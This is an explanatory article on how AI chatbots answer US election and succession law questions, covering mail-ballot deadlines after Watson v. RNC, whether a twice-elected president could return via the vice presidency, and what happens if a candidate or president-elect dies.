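# How AI assistants should answer contested questions about election and succession law

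## What makes a question about election or succession law hard for an assistant?

AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and AI-written search summaries. People ask them about election law, such as who may run, how to register and when a mailed ballot must arrive, and about succession law, which decides who takes office when a leader dies, resigns or cannot serve. Some of these questions have had the same answer for decades. Others have answers that depend on the county, have changed in the last month, or are disputed among lawyers, and the wording of a question rarely shows which kind it is. Nearly all the research on how assistants handle these questions comes from the United States, where elections run under fifty sets of state rules. Local differences would matter less in a country with a single national election authority, though rules there change too.

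### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots. It also found that 24% use them daily, 42% use them to search for information and 13% use them to get news.

Far fewer people use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a second Pew survey, of 5,273 adults in mid-October, in which 8% were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that this is 15% of chatbot users, and that the share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those using chatbots for election information, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted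 to check something they had heard, and 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. That last group is about 3% of all adults, perhaps eight million people, though the survey breakdown is based on only 427 respondents and has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points. The breakdown has no separate figure for questions about eligibility or succession.

Other polls give larger numbers because their questions were different. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai (2026), describes a May poll by the firm Change Research in which 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but that figure measures planned use, not actual use. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves well over 8% who sometimes did,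 but "politics" covers far more than an election. All of these figures leave out people who see an AI answer without looking for one. Six in ten adults in Pew's February survey read the AI summaries above search results. Someone who types a registration question into a search engine may get an assistant's answer without thinking of it as using AI.

### Four kinds of question

Some questions are settled in law but disputed in public, such as whether Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 or whether voters can elect the same president a third time. The right reply gives the answer and its basis, and if it mentions the dispute, it makes clear that the dispute has not changed the answer. The usual failure is false balance, or presenting two sides as equally supported when the law or the evidence favours one. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test of several chatbots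 in which a version of Claude, asked about fraud in Georgia, called the allegations "a complex political issue" and left out the multiple official reviews that had upheld the result.

Other questions are unsettled, meaning that competent lawyers disagree and no court has ruled decisively. One example is whether a president who has already been elected twice could return to office through the vice presidency. A flat yes or no would be false certainty, so a good reply sets out the competing readings and says that no court has chosen between them. Unsettled questions are easy to confuse with settled ones that people are angry about, since both produce a lot of argument. A useful test is whether lawyers who read the same text carefully reach different conclusions. If they do, the question is open, but if the dispute is mainly among politicians and their supporters, it may well be settled.

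Conditional rules are also hard because their result depends on facts the user may not have given, such as state, county, date or voter status. For example, the answer to "Can I still register two weeks before the election?" depends on the state. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, yet PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that four of five chatbots in the 2024 test wrongly told users there that registration would close weeks before Election Day. Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty, conditions or disagreement. Only the conditions are useful here, because Nevada's law is certain and the assistant just doesn't know where the user lives. It should ask for the state or explain how the answer varies.

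Finally, litigation or new legislation may be changing the rule while people are asking about it. The reply should therefore include a date, give the rule in force on the date asked about, accounting for amendments, expiry dates and court orders, and name any pending case that could change it. A stale answer is one that was once correct but describes a superseded rule, date or office-holder. It can be hard to catch because a user who checks it may find an old but genuine source that supports it.

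The label that fits a question can change in a single day. Until 29 June 2026, lawyers disagreed about whether federal law forbids states to count mail ballots that arrive after Election Day. On that day, the Supreme Court held that it does not. The rule for voters is still conditional on the state, because each state may choose its own deadline.

### Which law prevails

The ballot case, *Watson v. Republican National Committee*, involves nearly every layer of American election law, so it is a good example of how the layers fit together.

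States run elections because the Constitution, the highest law, gives them that role. Each state's legislature sets the times, places and manner of congressional elections, unless Congress steps in, and decides how the state chooses its presidential electors, the people who formally elect the president. According to *AI and Elections* (2026), by the nonprofit States United, secretaries of state and other chief election officials work with county and municipal clerks to set procedures, keep the registration databases, administer mail voting and certify results. Details can differ down to the precinct.

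Federal statutes come next and override conflicting state law. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Watson v. Republican National Committee et al* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three that set the election of the president, senators and representatives on a Tuesday in November. State law ranks below federal statutes, and each state's constitution ranks above its statutes. A Mississippi statute lets officials count a mail ballot postmarked by Election Day if it arrives within five business days after that day.

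The Republican National Committee, the state party and two voters argued that Mississippi's grace period for mail-in ballots conflicts with federal law. They said that if Congress fixes the day of the election, ballots must arrive by that day. A federal district court disagreed and upheld the state law, as Voting Rights Lab's *Supreme Court Upholds Ballot Postmark Grace Period Laws* (2026) recounts. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, ruled against the law in October 2024, News From The States reported. The Supreme Court then sided with Mississippi, five to four. According to Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026), the majority reasoned that the federal statutes require voters to make their choice on Election Day but set no deadline for officials to receive the ballots.

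A court decides which of the written layers of law governs and what the text means, so its order is not really a separate layer. The order controls within that court's territory until the court or a higher one changes it. An assistant may also need to know that an appeals court's ruling binds only its own group of states. Presidential orders have less force in this area than headlines suggest. In 2025 President Trump tried to require by executive order that mail ballots arrive by the end of Election Day, and federal courts blocked much of that order. An assistant working from news stories about the signing could easily report the order as the rule.

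Official guidance is the lowest layer of authority. It explains the law and cannot change it, though it is often the most useful layer for an ordinary voter to read. The Alaska Division of Elections' *States may count mail ballots that arrive after Election Day* (2026), published on the day of the ruling, correctly says that the timing depends on state law. But like several other summaries of the case, it gives Mississippi's limit as five days, when the statute allows five business days. For the election of 3 November 2026, a ballot arriving in Mississippi on Monday 9 November is in time under the statute but late according to the summary. Alaska's officials are not responsible for Mississippi's deadline, which is a reason to prefer each state's own election office for that state's rules.

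Even the number of states affected depends on what one counts. The Court referred to roughly 30 states that accept at least some absentee ballots after Election Day. *What the Watson v. Republican National Committee Decision Means* (2026), from the think tank R Street, lists Mississippi and 13 others, while Coyle's *Justices rule that states may count late-arriving election ballots* (2026) gives at least 18 states and territories besides Mississippi. The Court's larger figure probably includes states that extend the deadline only for some voters, such as those in the military or overseas. An assistant that repeats the Court's figure to a civilian voter in the United States may therefore mislead them, even though the figure is accurate.

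### How an assistant produces an answer

Suppose a voter asks in October 2026, "Will my mail ballot count if it arrives two days after Election Day?" The assistant may take up to four steps to reply, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer.

The assistant's language model is first trained to predict text using a fixed collection of documents, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the page where the company publishes its instructions to Claude, lists the reliable cutoff as the end of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, and the beginning of August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. Neither model's training data could include a June 2026 ruling. Relying only on that data, either model might give our voter the Fifth Circuit's view, which the Supreme Court has since rejected.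 Anthropic had the same problem when France called a snap election in 2024. The company later wrote that its model, trained only through April of that year, could not give accurate information about the new timing.

Models can also get rules wrong that predate their training cutoff. The training text mixes rules from many years and fifty states, and the model does not neatly store each rule with its date and place. Nevada's same-day registration was about five years old when the chatbots got it wrong, so the cutoff is a poor explanation for that error. More likely, the models repeated what is true in many other states.

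Next, the company trains the model in how to respond, which shapes its tone and caution. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic describes "character training", which rewards responses that reflect chosen values and traits, including equal depth and rigour for different political viewpoints. That is sensible for questions of opinion, but the same habit produces false balance on questions of fact. Training that favours crisp, helpful replies carries the opposite risk, because such replies tend to drop conditions like the one our voter needs ("if your state allows it, and if the postmark is in time"). The standard measure of whether the caution is well placed is calibration, the match between how confident answers are and how often they are right. Testers check for political slant with matched pairs of prompts that differ only in party or person, which reveal unequal treatment.

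The operator, the company that runs the assistant, then adds written instructions, often including today's date, that the model receives with every conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells Claude to state settled facts and broad consensus plainly and to give no verdict on what is contested. This policy fits the four kinds of question rather well, but the model still has to work out which kind it is facing. If it misjudges the kind, following the instruction leads it to the wrong sort of answer.

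Instructions written for everyday use can also work poorly for election law. The Opus 4.7 prompt generally directs Claude to make a reasonable attempt when minor details are missing, and to ask first only when the request can't be answered without the missing detail. It also encourages Claude to look up the person's location where a tool allows, but a model that treats the voter's state as a minor detail will still give our voter a general national answer instead of the local one they need.

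Operators also use instructions to correct errors from earlier steps. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. He explained that without that line the model would answer that Trump was not president, because its training data ended too early and also contained his false claim to have won in 2020. The prompt for Claude 4.7, which had a later training cutoff, omitted the line. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and apps, and updates to them do not apply to the programming interface through which other businesses build products on Claude, so two assistants built on the same model can answer the same voter differently.

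The last, optional step is retrieval, in which the assistant searches the web or a database while answering and uses what it finds. Retrieval is the main remedy for a stale memory, but it doesn't always happen. Anthropic tried more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. The company took this as evidence that users consistently reach current information, but the models still did not search on 8% and 5% of the prompts. The test also did not measure how many of the resulting answers were right. A search for our voter's question could bring up a 2024 article on the Fifth Circuit's decision, or the correct page for the wrong state.

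One way to reduce that risk is to give the assistant a maintained source instead of the open web. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now draws on data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials and monitors them for changes. This should help a good deal with the mail-ballot question. OpenAI does not list who may hold an office, or who succeeds to it, among the subjects covered, so the assistant presumably still relies on its training and an ordinary web search for those questions.

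## Can a twice-elected president serve again?

Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 and 2024, and in 2026 he was still hinting at another run. When a reporter asked him in August whether he was serious, he said the law against it is "very strong". Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) reports that he did not answer a follow-up question about whether that meant no.

Someone who asks an assistant whether Trump can have a third term could mean any of three things. The first is whether a person who has won two presidential elections can win a third, and the second is whether it matters that the two terms were not consecutive. Both questions are settled, and the answer to each is no. The third is whether the person could become vice president, or hold another office in the line of succession, and take over when the president leaves. That question is unsettled, so an assistant that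 treats all three alike will get at least one of them wrong.

### The wording

The Twenty-Second Amendment, which the states ratified in 1951 after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections, begins: "No person shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice." Under its next clause, anyone who has served more than two years of a term that someone else won can be elected only once. A vice president who takes over with three years left can win one election, and one who takes over with a year left can win two.

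Two older provisions use a different word, "eligible". Article II of the original Constitution requires anyone "eligible to the Office of President" to be a natural-born citizen, to be at least 35 years old and to have lived in the country for fourteen years. The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, created separate votes for president and vice president. Its last sentence provides that "no person constitutionally ineligible to the office of President shall be eligible ...".

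Trump cannot be *elected* president again. The Twelfth Amendment keeps him out of the vice presidency only if being barred from election also makes him *ineligible* to be president, and most of the argument about the third question is over whether it does. If "ineligible" means something narrower, such as being too young or foreign-born, he can be vice president and might then inherit the presidency.

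### A third election

The amendment's opening words bar a twice-elected president from being elected again. For *Can Donald Trump become a three-term president?*, Jacobson (2025) asked constitutional scholars about this on behalf of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They described the bar as ironclad, though several saw a possible way back into office without a third election. Peabody and Gant (1999), the best-known defenders of the vice-presidential route, also accept the bar. In *The Twice and Future President*, they argue that the amendment forbids only the re-election of someone who has already won twice.

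Only another amendment could remove the bar. Bomboy (2024) explains in *The 22nd Amendment and Presidential Service Beyond Two Terms* that a repeal would need ratification by 38 states, and that the country has repealed only one amendment, the one that established Prohibition.

It is safer for an assistant to write that a twice-elected president cannot be elected again than that they cannot run again. Peabody and Gant point out that nothing in the Constitution seems to stop such a person from campaigning.

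### Terms that were not consecutive

Donald Trump and Grover Cleveland are the only presidents to have won two terms with a gap between them. In December 2024 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, suggested that the gap might make a third election lawful. Vyas rejects this argument in *No Third Term* (2026).

The amendment has no word such as "consecutive", and Vyas shows that the Senate considered adding one. In March 1947 Senator Warren Magnuson proposed limiting presidents to two "successive terms", and the Senate rejected the proposal, 50 to 34. The concept was familiar at the time. New Jersey limited governors' successive terms in its new constitution in 1947, the same year it ratified the amendment, and Congress used "consecutive" in a 1950 law on the National Science Board.

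Vyas's newspaper evidence is less solid. Papers in Texas, Pennsylvania and Iowa reported in February 1947 that the pending amendment treated successive and non-successive terms alike. But they were describing the House's earlier version, since the Senate did not write the final text until March. Vyas also found an advertisement and a news report from 1951 that described the new limit as two "successive" terms. These weaknesses don't change the answer, because the Senate had the chance to exempt nonconsecutive terms and refused.

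### The draft that Congress dropped

The third question is harder. Arguments about it usually start with the amendment's drafting history, which Peabody and Gant trace through several versions, all from the first three months of 1947.

| Version | Whom it covered | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| House, as introduced | Anyone who had served during any part of two terms | Being chosen, serving, or being "eligible to hold the office" |
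| House, as passed | Anyone who had served during all or part of two terms | Holding the office, for which the person would be "ineligible" |
| Senate committee | Anyone who had held the office or acted as president for at least 365 days in each of two terms | Holding the office or acting as president |
| Final text | Anyone elected twice, or elected once after serving more than two years of another person's term | Election |

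The earlier versions would have closed most ways back into office, elected or not. The final text mentions only election.

Magnuson and Senator Tydings objected to the broad wording mainly because they thought it unfair to a vice president who inherits the office when a president dies and then wants to run for it. Under the committee's text, a year of inherited service would have counted as a whole term. Senator Robert Taft's compromise counted inherited service only if it lasted more than two years, and it limited how many times a person could be elected instead of how long they could serve. The Senate passed it 59 to 23, and the House accepted it 81 to 29.

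In 1999 Peabody and Gant presumed that Congress had left the gap "unwittingly". In an NPR story on the website of Michigan Public (2025), Peabody instead said that there "definitely was awareness" that the narrower language would miss some scenarios. The record partly supports both views. Senators knew that people could become president without winning an election, because Harry Truman had just done so. But Peabody and Gant found no sign that anyone in Congress had imagined a president winning two elections and then returning by succession. The dropped draft is therefore good evidence that Congress chose the word "elected" knowingly, but not that it meant to let a twice-elected president return this way.

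### The case that the route is open

Peabody and Gant start from the text of the amendment, which limits elections, and count six ways under the Constitution to become president, or to act as president, without being elected to the office. A vice president can succeed a president who dies, resigns or is removed, or can act for one who is ill. A vice president-elect can take over if the president-elect dies before the term begins, or can act as president if nobody has been validly chosen by then. The law on succession can also pass the job to another official. Finally, the House of Representatives can choose a president if no candidate wins a majority of electoral votes. Peabody and Gant expect lawyers to find this last route the most suspect, because it depends on treating the House's choice as something other than an election.

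The main obstacle is the Twelfth Amendment, which bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" from the vice presidency. One reply is that no limit on re-election existed in 1804, so "ineligible" probably referred to Article II's rules on citizenship, age and residence. This is not very persuasive alone, because such a general phrase can easily cover restrictions added by a later amendment. Another reply is that the clause may exclude only people who would *become* president, not those who would temporarily act as president.

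Their most important reply is that a twice-elected president is still eligible for the office, since he or she can reach it without being elected. They admit that this looks circular if the only way left to reach it is through the vice presidency. They therefore rely on the line of succession and selection by the House, so their argument is only as strong as the case for those two routes.

Coenen (2015), a law professor, also argues that a twice-elected president may become vice president by election or appointment, succeed to the presidency and serve out the rest of the term. In *The Twice and Future President Revisited*, Peabody (2016) quotes Coenen's view that it is "strained in the extreme" to find a rule of ineligibility in an amendment from which Congress had removed that language during drafting.

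This is the best argument on the open side, but the change from "ineligible" to "elected" may have been a side effect of fixing a different problem. On Peabody and Gant's own account, the senators argued mostly about *whom* the limit should cover, and whether a year or two spent finishing a predecessor's term should count. They gave little attention to what the limit would stop those people from doing.

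History offers little support. In January 1960, near the end of his second term, Dwight Eisenhower joked with reporters about whether he could run for vice president. Two weeks later he said that, according to a Justice Department report, it was "absolutely legal". Peabody and Gant wrote to Eisenhower's attorney general, William Rogers, who did not remember such a report and called the idea outrageous. The *New York Times* had reported in 1960 that White House insiders believed Eisenhower would be skipped in the line of succession if he were vice president and the presidency became vacant. This is a third position, that a twice-elected president can be vice president but cannot succeed to the presidency.

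### The case that it is closed

Quiroga (2025), in *Unelectable Is Ineligible*, argues that a twice-elected president cannot serve again by any route. He builds on two constitutional scholars, Akhil Amar and Eugene Volokh, who hold that "eligible" in the Twelfth Amendment includes "electable". Amar notes that the words share a Latin root and that dictionaries still list one as a meaning of the other. Volokh cites nineteenth-century legal dictionaries that defined "eligible" as having the capacity to be elected. If they are right, a person who cannot lawfully be elected president cannot be vice president either.

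Peabody replies that "eligible" must mean more than "electable", because Article II's rules on age and citizenship are also rules of eligibility, and they surely apply however someone reaches the office. The Twelfth Amendment's sentence on eligibility also comes immediately after a passage on how the Senate chooses a vice president when no candidate has a majority, which is an odd place for a rule about elections. Even if Amar and Volokh are right, Peabody adds, their reading might still let a president appoint a twice-elected predecessor to a vacant vice presidency. Quiroga thinks their reading would rule out appointment too.

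Quiroga's own contribution is evidence from the convention that wrote the Constitution in 1787. The Virginia Plan, an early proposal, would have made the executive "ineligible a second time". A committee later changed this to a rule that the president "shall not be elected a second Time", apparently without meaning to change its effect. The most striking evidence is the eligibility clause. In the version the delegates approved on 7 September, only natural-born or existing citizens could be "eligible" to the office, and nobody under 35 could be "elected" to it. A committee responsible for style then replaced "elected" with "eligible", and nobody objected. Quiroga observes that if the two words had meant different things, the approved version would have barred a naturalized citizen such as Arnold Schwarzenegger from the presidency altogether but let a 22-year-old succeed to it.

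The history is useful, and earlier writers on term limits had largely ignored it, but it does not settle the matter. The delegates were mostly discussing whether a sitting president could be chosen again. In that case "not eligible" and "not electable" lead to the same result, so the delegates had little reason to distinguish them. In 1947 Congress had drafts with both kinds of wording. Quiroga accepts that the words may have meant something different by then, but he claims that the Twenty-Second Amendment left the older meaning of eligibility in place. A judge who gives more weight to the 1947 drafts could reasonably disagree.

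Other critics rely on the amendment's purpose. In FactCheck.org's *Legal Scholars Dispute Constitutional ‘Loophole’ for a Third Trump Term* (2025), the law professor Paul Gowder points out that under the open reading, a president who kept finding willing running mates could serve for life, which is what the amendment's drafters feared. Kermit Roosevelt, also a law professor, adds that a long-serving president accumulates power in the same way no matter how the third term begins. The law professor David Super relies instead on the Twelfth Amendment, which he reads as making the qualifications for president and vice president identical.

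Peabody replies that the amendment's purpose is hard to determine beyond preventing another Roosevelt. State legislatures ratified it with little public debate. In a 1949 poll, 49% of Americans opposed a ban on third terms and 43% supported one, but the poll is little evidence of how people understood the amendment.

Vyas has better evidence on that point. In 1951 the *New York Times* and the Associated Press both reported that the amendment would limit any president to ten years in office. The figure adds two elected terms to the two years of inherited service that the amendment doesn't count. If readers took ten years as an absolute cap, a twice-elected president could not return for a full third term. But the cap would still allow a return for the last two years of someone else's term, so this evidence does not rule out every return. The reporters were also probably calculating for the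 usual case, in which the inherited years come first.

### Other offices in the line of succession

The Twelfth Amendment's eligibility rule covers only the vice presidency. A twice-elected president might become Speaker of the House or secretary of state, and then become president if everyone ahead in the line of succession left office. Congress has excluded anyone who is not constitutionally eligible to be president from that line, but it did so by ordinary statute, and the exclusion raises the same question about what "eligible" means.

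ABA Journal's *Can Trump serve third term?* reports Amar's view that Trump could not be JD Vance's vice president but could return to the presidency through the cabinet if Congress removed the eligibility rule from the succession law. "There is a possible loophole," Amar told the *Wall Street Journal*. "I wish it weren't true, but there is." Quiroga's argument from Article II is partly an attempt to close this loophole, because an eligibility rule in the Constitution would survive any change to the statute. An assistant that cites Amar for the view that the Constitution blocks every route is misreporting him.

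### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on any of the three questions. Peabody and Gant searched in 1999 and found no reported decision that depended on the meaning of the Twenty-Second Amendment. Quiroga and Vyas cite none from the years since.

Judges have mentioned the amendment in passing. In 1977 a federal trial court wrote that it prohibited Richard Nixon from "regaining" the presidency. Twenty years later the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, described it as a lifetime ban on the office. Both remarks favour the closed reading, but neither is binding because neither case was about a president trying to return. Vyas quotes a 2024 opinion in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed "a maximum of two elected terms" among the Constitution's clear rules. That supports a firm no to the first two questions but doesn't resolve the third, because his wording,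 like the amendment's, is about being elected.

The constitutional text is clear enough to settle the first two questions without a court ruling. There is no ruling because courts decide actual disputes, and nobody who has won two elections since 1951 has tried to win a third.

If Trump appeared on a ballot, the first dispute might be over who can remove him. In *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not exclude him under the Fourteenth Amendment's ban on insurrectionists, because enforcing that ban was a job for Congress. Jacobson suggests that the decision could help him again. Berin Szóka argues in a Bulwark opinion piece, *Think Trump Can't Run Again in 2028?*, that the Twenty-Second Amendment is different because it has no comparable enforcement clause and depends only on counting elections. Szóka's distinction is convincing for a presidential candidacy,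 but for a vice-presidential one, officials would first have to decide what "ineligible" means.

The *Constitution Annotated*, the official commentary from the Library of Congress, does not settle whether a twice-elected president can become vice president. The text on Justia's *Twenty-Second Amendment of the US Constitution* states that the amendment "bars only the election of two-term Presidents" but leaves open whether such a person is "ineligible" under the Twelfth Amendment.

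In the spring of 2025, the experts FactCheck.org contacted called the loophole argument implausible, while several of the experts PolitiFact interviewed thought it might work. The law professor Ilya Somin told PolitiFact that Trump is probably ineligible but that the issue "is not airtight". An assistant that retrieves only one of these articles could easily give a lopsided account of expert opinion.

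### A model answer

Here is how an assistant might reply in December 2026 to someone who asks whether Trump can serve a third term:

> No one can be elected president more than twice, even for non-consecutive terms, so Trump cannot be elected again without a new constitutional amendment. Lawyers disagree about whether he could become vice president and then take over. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone "ineligible" to be president from the vice presidency. Some scholars say this includes a person who can no longer be elected president. Others say the two-term limit restricts only elections, and that Congress dropped a broader version of it. Many scholars, including some who see a gap in the wording, think using that gap would defeat the purpose of the limit. Lawyers have a similar dispute about other offices in the line of succession. No court has decided the issue, and any attempt would almost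 certainly end up in court.

The reply states the settled part first and expresses uncertainty only about the open question. It also explains the reason for the disagreement, so a reader can check the two words that matter. It leaves out Trump's intentions because they don't affect whether the vice-presidential plan is lawful. According to LADbible's *AI weighs in on legal loophole* (2026), he has said that he would rule out the plan as "too cute".

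Apart from the sentence on consecutive terms, the reply should read the same for Bill Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama, so asking the question about a president from each party is a good test for bias. The issue has come up before, and for both parties. Peabody recalls that Hillary Clinton said in 2015 that choosing her husband as vice president had crossed her mind, but that the Constitution made him ineligible.

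### Three ways to get it wrong

The AI company Opper asked six models whether any loophole would let Trump "run again in 2028". Five voted no and one voted yes. The undated poll, *Is there a slight chance or any other loophole in law*, was online by May 2026. Each model answered one wording once, so the poll can illustrate mistakes but cannot show how often models make them.

One mistake is to say that a twice-elected president has no legal way back to office. A no vote was reasonable because the poll asked about running again, but some explanations went too far. Sonar Pro wrote that no legal loopholes exist and did not mention the vice presidency. Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 did mention it, but both wrote as if the Twelfth Amendment plainly rules it out. Kimi K2.5 also raised the possibility of returning as Speaker of the House, then cited the Twelfth Amendment to rule out succession, although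 that amendment does not mention Speakers. These explanations treat unsettled questions as settled, and a user who later reads Peabody or Coenen may also doubt the part of the answer that was correct.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the model answer. GPT-5.4 called the succession theories highly disputed and predicted an immediate legal challenge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the Twelfth Amendment "would likely bar" a twice-elected president from the vice presidency. It also dismissed the routes as extremely unlikely scenarios rather than genuine loopholes, which is a mistake because an unlikely route can still be legal.

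The opposite mistake is to call the whole subject unsettled. None of the six models did this, but the phrase "third term" could easily lead an assistant into it, because it can mean a third election or a third period in office. Vyas cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline from December 2025 reporting that the lawyer Alan Dershowitz had told Trump it was unclear whether a third term would be constitutional. An assistant that summarised that headline might reply, "Scholars disagree about whether Trump can have a third term." A reader would reasonably take that to mean that he might be allowed to win in 2028. The reply would therefore give false balance on whether he can be elected again, which is what most people are asking.

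The last mistake is reasoning correctly from an outdated fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro cast the only yes vote in the poll. It quoted the amendment accurately, explained that a second victory would bar Trump from being elected again, and described the vice-presidential theory as untested. But it stated that he had been elected only once, in 2016, and treated the 2024 election as still to come. Opper's summary of the poll called this a "literalist approach" and did not mention the factual error.

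Several of the no votes had the same problem. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote "If he wins in 2024", and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 also made his second victory conditional. Only Sonar Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stated plainly that he had won twice. A grader who checked only the yes or no would have marked Grok's answer correct, even though it relied on the same outdated information as Gemini's.

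## Who takes office if a candidate or president-elect dies?

In the United States, the running mate would take office if the death fell on some dates, would probably do so on others, and would not automatically do so on the rest. Voters choose a president in November, electors in each state cast the formal votes in December, Congress counts those votes in January, and the winner takes office at noon on 20 January. A different rule applies between each of these steps and the next, so a death one day later can change the answer.

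The table shows what happens if the presidential candidate of the winning party dies, using the dates for the next presidential election.

| Date of death | Governing rule | Who takes over | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Election Day, 7 November 2028 | Party rules and state ballot laws | The party's new nominee | Yes for the nomination, less so for the ballots |
| From then until the electors vote on 19 December | Party rules and state elector laws | Whoever the electors choose | No |
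| From then until Congress counts the votes, normally on 6 January 2029 | Probably the Twentieth Amendment | Probably the running mate | No |
| From then until noon on 20 January | Twentieth Amendment | The running mate | Yes |
| After noon on 20 January | Twenty-Fifth Amendment | The vice president | Yes |

### Before Election Day

If a nominee dies after the party's convention, the party chooses a replacement under its own rules. *Presidential Elections* (2020), a report from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the procedures. The Democratic National Committee would hold a special meeting and choose by majority vote, with one vote per member. The Republican National Committee could recall the convention or choose the nominee itself, with each state's three members together casting as many votes as the state had convention delegates. Neither party promotes the running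 mate automatically. An assistant should check the current rules, because the report relies on 2018 versions and the parties can amend them.

Getting the new name onto the ballot is harder. Each state has its own deadline for changes, and in 2024 a chatbot misled voters about those deadlines. When Vice President James Sherman died six days before the 1912 election, it was too late to replace him on the ballot. His ticket won only eight electors, who voted for Nicholas Butler, the president of Columbia University, for vice president. The Congressional Research Service says the Republican National Committee chose Butler. But *Of Death and Deadlocks* (Kalt, 2017) cites an almanac from the period which reported that the committee called off its meeting, so the electors may have chosen him themselves.

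The death of a presidential nominee just before the election would cause much more trouble. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Akhil Amar asked whether state officials would even count votes for someone everyone knew was dead (Amar 1994). Writing in the running mate's name could also fail, because most states count votes for a pair of candidates. If 60% of voters wanted the running mate as president but divided evenly between two vice-presidential candidates, each pair would get 30% and could lose to a pair with 40%. Amar urged Congress to provide for delaying the election by up to four weeks in such a case, but Congress has not done so.

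### Between Election Day and the electors' meeting

News organisations call the winner "president-elect" from election night, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the title is only a courtesy until the electors vote. Until then, the winner is still a party nominee, so if the winner died, the party would again choose a replacement.

If a candidate dies after Election Day but before the electors vote, the party's choice of a replacement would be little more than a recommendation, because voters have already chosen the electors. Most electors are party loyalists and would probably follow it, but some might argue that the death freed them to vote for anyone. In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish or replace electors who break their pledges, but a footnote specified that the decision does not let states bind electors to a dead candidate.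 Some states' laws release electors in that situation, and others do not mention it. An assistant therefore cannot promise that the running mate, or the party's chosen replacement, would become president.

The only precedent is Horace Greeley, who lost the 1872 election to Ulysses Grant and died 24 days later, before the electors met. His party named no replacement. Of his 66 electors, 42 voted for Thomas Hendricks, the newly elected governor of Indiana, 18 for Greeley's running mate, three for two other people and three for Greeley himself.

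Congress then refused to count the three votes for Greeley. Kalt reports that the Senate voted 44 to 19 to count them and the House voted 101 to 99 against. At the time, Congress's rule required both chambers to approve a disputed vote. Kalt considers that rule probably unconstitutional, and Congress soon abandoned it. Under current law, both chambers must agree to reject a vote, so Greeley's votes would be counted if the chambers split the same way today.

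Official sources on this subject can be wrong or out of date. A footnote in *Presidential Succession* (Neale 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, states that most of Greeley's electors voted for him after he died and that Congress rejected those votes. Only three electors voted for him, the number given in Neale's other report for the service, on candidate vacancies. Both reports say the electors meet on a Monday, but Congress amended the law in December 2022, and they now meet on a Tuesday.

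Greeley had already lost, so little depended on his three votes. If a winning candidate died, electors would have to guess whether Congress would count votes for that person. Amar thinks electors should still vote for the dead winner and Congress should count the votes, because the running mate would then become president on 20 January. He proposed a law guaranteeing in advance that such votes would be counted, but Congress never passed one.

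### Is there a president-elect before Congress counts the votes?

The hardest case is a death in the roughly three weeks between the electors' vote and Congress's count. Suppose Smith wins the presidency with Jones as running mate, the electors vote for them on 19 December, and Smith dies on 27 December.

Section 3 of the Twentieth Amendment, ratified in 1933, provides that if the president-elect has died by the time the new term begins, "the Vice President elect shall become President", but it does not define "President elect". Suppose the winning candidate dies after the electors vote but before Congress counts their votes. If the electors' votes made the candidate president-elect, the running mate becomes president on 20 January. If a candidate becomes president-elect only when Congress counts the votes, the result depends on whether Congress counts votes for someone who has died.

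The best evidence for the earlier date is the amendment's drafting history. The House Committee on Elections added most of Section 3 to cover cases in which nobody could take office as president on the appointed day. In its 1932 report on the amendment, a House committee wrote that "the person becomes the President elect as soon as the votes are cast" and that whether Congress had counted them was "immaterial". The Congressional Research Service concludes that this "arguably settles the question" and that most scholars agree.

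The argument for the later date relies on older parts of the Constitution. Under Article II and the Twelfth Amendment, Congress opens the electors' certificates, the votes "shall then be counted", and the person with the most votes becomes president if that number is a majority. Amar reads these provisions to mean that the president is formally elected when the votes are counted. He also points out that the committee's definition was left out of the amendment. The committee assumed in the same report that the newly elected Congress would do the counting, which the amendment does not expressly require either. Kalt's essay for the Heritage Foundation, *The Presidential Terms Amendment* (2025), still lists the date on which someone becomes president-elect as an open question.

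The Greeley precedent is weaker in this case than it first appears. Congress's stated reason for rejecting Greeley's votes was that he had died "before the votes were cast", whereas Smith was alive when the electors voted. The committee did decline to repudiate the precedent, as Amar notes, and a hostile Congress might still try to use it against Smith.

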